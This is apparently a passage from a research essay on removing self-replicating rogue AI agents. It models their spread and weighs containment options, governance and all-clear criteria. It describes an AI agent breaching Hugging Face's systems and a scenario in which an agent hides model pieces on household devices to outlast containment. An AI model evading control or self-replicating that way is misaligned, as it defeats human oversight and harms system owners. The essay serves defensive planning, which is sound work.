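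The slow end of patching looks much as it did in 2002. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that a lot of the internet was still vulnerable. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions got no official release with the fix. For some of these versions, PHP published only source code changes, which administrators had to build in themselves. In Rescorla's study, too, the oldest versions were the ones nobody had fixed before the worm arrived.

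Censys counts patched servers daily, so someone could fit a curve like Rescorla's to its data, though nobody seems to have published one. Censys relies on the version number a server reports, and sonic0002 (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that a fully patched Ubuntu server can still report an old one. The curve would then make patching look slower than it was.

AI may also be speeding up finding security holes more than fixing them. The PHP Foundation told Reuters that it was getting more bug reports while its number of contributors stayed about the same (Whittaker).

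Patching slows an AI agent mainly by lowering β. If the agent picks targets at random and owners patch half of the vulnerable machines, its attempts succeed half as often, and a three-day doubling time becomes six days. At the Mirai quarantine rate, defenders would then clear the infection in about seven months, whereas without the patching they would never clear it.

A patch doesn't protect a machine forever, however. On 23 November, a month after the PHP fix, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a new flaw that reopened the same route. An agent that keeps looking for holes would make use of such a flaw. The model can include this by letting each cleaned machine stay immune for an average of L days before it becomes vulnerable again. The infected share then settles at

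I/N = (1 − γ/β) × 1/(1 + γL)

With a three-day doubling time, the quarantine rate of 0.18 and immunity that lasts 33 days, about 3% of machines stay infected instead of 22%. Defenders would still never remove the infection completely.

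## Proposals for removing rogue AI agents

Most plans for rogue AI are about prevention, and the few that cover what to do after agents have spread are recent. In November 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, one of several descriptions of an AI that copies itself across the world's computers. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines what the US government could do about such an AI on short notice. It concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a fuller plan for containment, removal and recovery.

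A measure can lower the growth rate β, raise the removal rate γ, extend coverage or prevent reinfection. Destroying many copies at once does none of these, so the population can grow back quickly. If the number of copies doubles every three days and defenders destroy 90% of them in one day, the population returns to its old size in about ten days.

| Option | Main effect | Who would have to act | Nearest worm precedent |
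|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off accounts and models | Lowers β, removes copies that rent a model | AI companies and model hosts | GitHub deleting infected packages |
| Stop unauthorised workloads | Raises γ for the most powerful machines | Cloud companies, owners of GPU servers | Police seizing botnet servers |
| Quarantine customers | Raises γ | Internet providers | Walled gardens for Mirai |
| Rebuild from clean copies | Raises γ, prevents some reinfection | Owners | Maersk after NotPetya |
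| Cut network links | Lowers β | Network operators, governments | Blocking Slammer's port |
| Release defensive agents | Raises γ and coverage | Whoever has legal authority over the machines | Welchia |

### Cutting off accounts and models

An agent that rents its model stops working when the company behind the model refuses its requests. In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives proposed the AI Kill Switch Act to ensure that companies can do this. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. According to Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*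 (2026), this power would apply when a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

This option causes little disruption if the company can tell which accounts belong to the agents. Otherwise, the company has to shut the model down for every customer.

The main objection to a cut-off is that agents could switch to an open-weight model. A cut-off would still slow the spread, because the agents would then need powerful machines or another company willing to host them.

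Defenders also have to know whose model an agent runs on. When Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, it didn't know which model was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later. Those agents were not spreading copies of themselves, but an outbreak that doubled every three days would have more than tripled in those five days.

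### Finding the machines that run the models

Cloud companies could look for agents running on their servers and switch those servers off. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND Europe report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends that governments and companies share more information, including about who is using computing power. Gruetzemacher proposes shutting down whole cloud regions in a serious incident.

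Shutting down GPU machines would work well against an agent like the Toronto worm, because most of its copies depended on a few of them. A hosting company can usually suspend a customer's server under its contract, so it may not need a court order. Closing a whole region would be much more disruptive, because it would also cut off every legitimate customer there.

Servers running rogue agents are difficult to identify. An agent using a stolen account would be running a language model on rented GPUs, as many paying customers do, so the company renting out the GPUs would need other evidence, such as a complaint from the account's owner or attacks coming from the server.

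Another weakness Gruetzemacher points out is that agents may have moved to consumer devices that the authorities can't easily reach. One of the plan's scenarios is a swarm of fairly simple agents, spread across cloud servers and household devices, that together are hard to eradicate. Cutting off the cloud servers would still give defenders more time to clean the devices, since the TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment ran a model very slowly.

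### Quarantining home customers

Internet providers could quarantine customers with infected devices in a walled garden, as one provider did with Mirai. Vermeer's study doesn't consider quarantine because it leaves out local measures. Quarantine still has better evidence than anything else in the table, because two trials tested it against Mirai.

Providers can already do this under their contracts with customers. But they bear the cost while most of the benefit goes to other people, so governments might have to pay them or require them to act.

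The strongest objection to quarantine is low coverage, which already limited its effect against Mirai. Agents could be even harder to spot, because their traffic can look like ordinary use. AI companies and model hosts could help by telling internet providers which home IP addresses the agents' requests come from, but they could not report an agent that runs its own model and never contacts them.

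### Rebuilding from clean copies

Hugging Face's recovery from the July attack is the best recent example of an owner removing everything an AI agent might have left behind. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff closed the holes the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. They also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and checked that Hugging Face's published software was clean.

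Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The agents had scattered code from a hacking exercise across the systems, and staff struggled to distinguish it from malware designed to hide itself. So they rebuilt any system they weren't sure about, much as Maersk did after NotPetya.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, credits the recovery partly to replacing credentials on a large scale and to having servers that staff could replace rather than repair. Its *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance* advises other companies to test whether they can recover quickly from known clean copies.

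Rebuilding does little for household devices, because nobody has authority over all of them. If an agent was already in every recent backup, the owner would have to reinstall the software from its original source and restore only the data.

Gruetzemacher considers a more extreme version, in which people replace the network and computing hardware. People could then be almost certain that the agents were gone, but Gruetzemacher thinks nobody would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

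### Cutting network links

A company can disconnect its own network in hours, as Maersk did. Vermeer examined whether the United States could do something similar to the whole internet, and considered three methods:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew these announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States.
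- **Shutting down the domain name system.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Nine are based in the United States. Stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an agent could use numerical addresses directly.
- **Disconnecting cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 exchanges where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic but would leave many other routes.

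Any of these would also disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems. Vermeer's strongest objection is that a shutdown would contain the agents but not remove them, and people would then have to organise the cleanup without the internet. Gruetzemacher replies that even a partial shutdown would disrupt the agents, but accepts that the agents would probably keep spreading.

A rough calculation shows that a short internet shutdown would delay the agents only briefly. Suppose it stops all spread for a week while defenders clean at the Mirai quarantine rate of 0.18 per day. The number of copies falls to e^(−0.18 × 7), or 28% of its original level. If cleaning continues at the same rate and the agents resume spreading with a doubling time of three days, before counting removals, the number returns to its original level about 25 days after the shutdown ends. This estimate is optimistic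 because providers can't show customers online notices while the internet is down.

Vermeer also considers exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but doubts that this is viable. Covering the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack. Any copies that survived could spread again, and people would have lost much of the equipment needed to remove them.

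### Releasing defensive agents

Vermeer calls AI tools highly speculative but thinks they are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown. One type, "hunter/killer AI", would break into infected machines and delete the rogue agent. The other, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue agent needs. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, also suggests that people may need to release agents that act as "white blood cells" on the internet.

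Unlike an internet provider with a fixed number of staff, hunter agents that multiply could keep up with a growing outbreak. Digital vermin would mainly lower β, but they would slow down every machine they entered.

The strongest objection is that people could lose control of the hunters too. An agent with enough freedom to defeat a rogue agent might also have enough to ignore its operators, and Vermeer thinks it may be impossible to make one that is both effective and controllable. Vermeer replies that hunters could run in data centres with plenty of computing power, while the rogue agent would have to steal its own. This might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunters under control.

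More computing power wouldn't solve the other problems. A hunter has to get into each machine, and a rogue agent could close the security holes it came in through, as Mirai does. The hunter could also overload networks, as Welchia did, and entering machines without permission would be illegal in many countries.

Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly after containment, since they can't immediately cut an agent off from the computers and networks it needs. This order seems sensible, because the tools would then be hunting an agent that could no longer spread freely.

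Defensive agents are much less risky if they work only on machines whose owners have agreed. Hugging Face used AI to help detect the July attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own servers. The Cloud Security Alliance now advises companies to have a tested open-weight model ready before an attack.

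### Who could give the order

The US government would depend heavily on private companies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior national security officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

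Participants thought the government had little ability to shut down infected systems, and they didn't know which ones to unplug first. They would have needed help from the companies that make and run the systems, some of them abroad. In one exercise, participants pointed out that the agents might have compromised the communications network needed to organise a response. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. The exercises are therefore better evidence of gaps in planning than of what a government would do.

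Participants also disagreed about how to respond until they knew who was responsible. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war, but would have wanted China's help to contain a rogue agent. They thought it would be very difficult to prepare for both. Groups in all four exercises wanted a way to contact China about rogue AI before a crisis.

In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would include commitments to disclose incidents. Both could make it quicker to find out whose agent is spreading, but as announced, neither gives one country the power to shut down machines in another.

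China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran crisis exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026).

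Even a government with the necessary powers would have to decide when to use them. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for involving other countries, and stresses that they must be involved early enough for joint containment to work. Chatham House argues that existing bodies, such as the UN's technology office, could prepare procedures without waiting for a treaty. Procedures would save time, but cloud companies, internet providers and computer owners would still have to do most of the removal work.

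### When a system is clean

Gruetzemacher's main rule is to remove the agents before lifting containment, because otherwise the outbreak can resume at almost its former size. The plan describes how an agent might prepare for the end of containment by splitting its model into pieces, hiding them on many household devices, and leaving a small program to monitor the news. Once the news showed that containment was ending, the program would reassemble the model and restart it.

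There seems to be no agreed standard for declaring a system free of rogue agents. Hugging Face's recovery and the worm cases suggest that an owner should meet at least these conditions:

- The owner has closed the way in.
- Staff have rebuilt every machine the agent could have reached, including doubtful cases.
- They have replaced every password and key stored on those machines.
- They have checked backups, stored software packages, and any notes or shared files that other agents read.
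- Monitoring has found no sign of the agent for a fixed period.

The length of that period depends on how good the monitoring is. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a security adviser, recommends blocking an attacker's known addresses for at least 30 days and recording every attempt to connect to them. An attempt after the cleanup suggests that staff missed a machine, or that the attacker used stolen credentials to get into another one.

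If monitoring has a 10% chance of noticing a surviving copy each day, the chance of missing it for 30 days is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the daily chance is 1%, the chance of missing it for 30 days is 74%, and it takes nearly 300 days of monitoring to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Owners should therefore test their monitoring, for example by planting a harmless program that behaves like the agent and timing how long staff take to find it.

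Somebody also has to be watching for alerts every day of the week. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. An outside check is useful too, because an owner may not know everywhere an agent has been. OpenAI (2026) brought in CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its account of what its models had done and which other organisations they had affected.

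Monitoring can't detect a copy that does nothing, so the only protection against dormant copies is to wipe or replace the machines that could hold them. A company can do this, but the owners of millions of household devices almost certainly won't.

An all-clear for the whole internet would therefore cover only active copies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, but the lowest applies only if nobody has seen signs of loss of control, even in research or testing. Laboratory experiments have already produced such signs, so this level can't mark the end of an outbreak. Kristoff's search for Slammer traffic in 2023 is a better model for an all-clear. An AI agent would be much harder to rule out this way, because it wouldn't need to send thousands of packets a second to random addresses as Slammer does.
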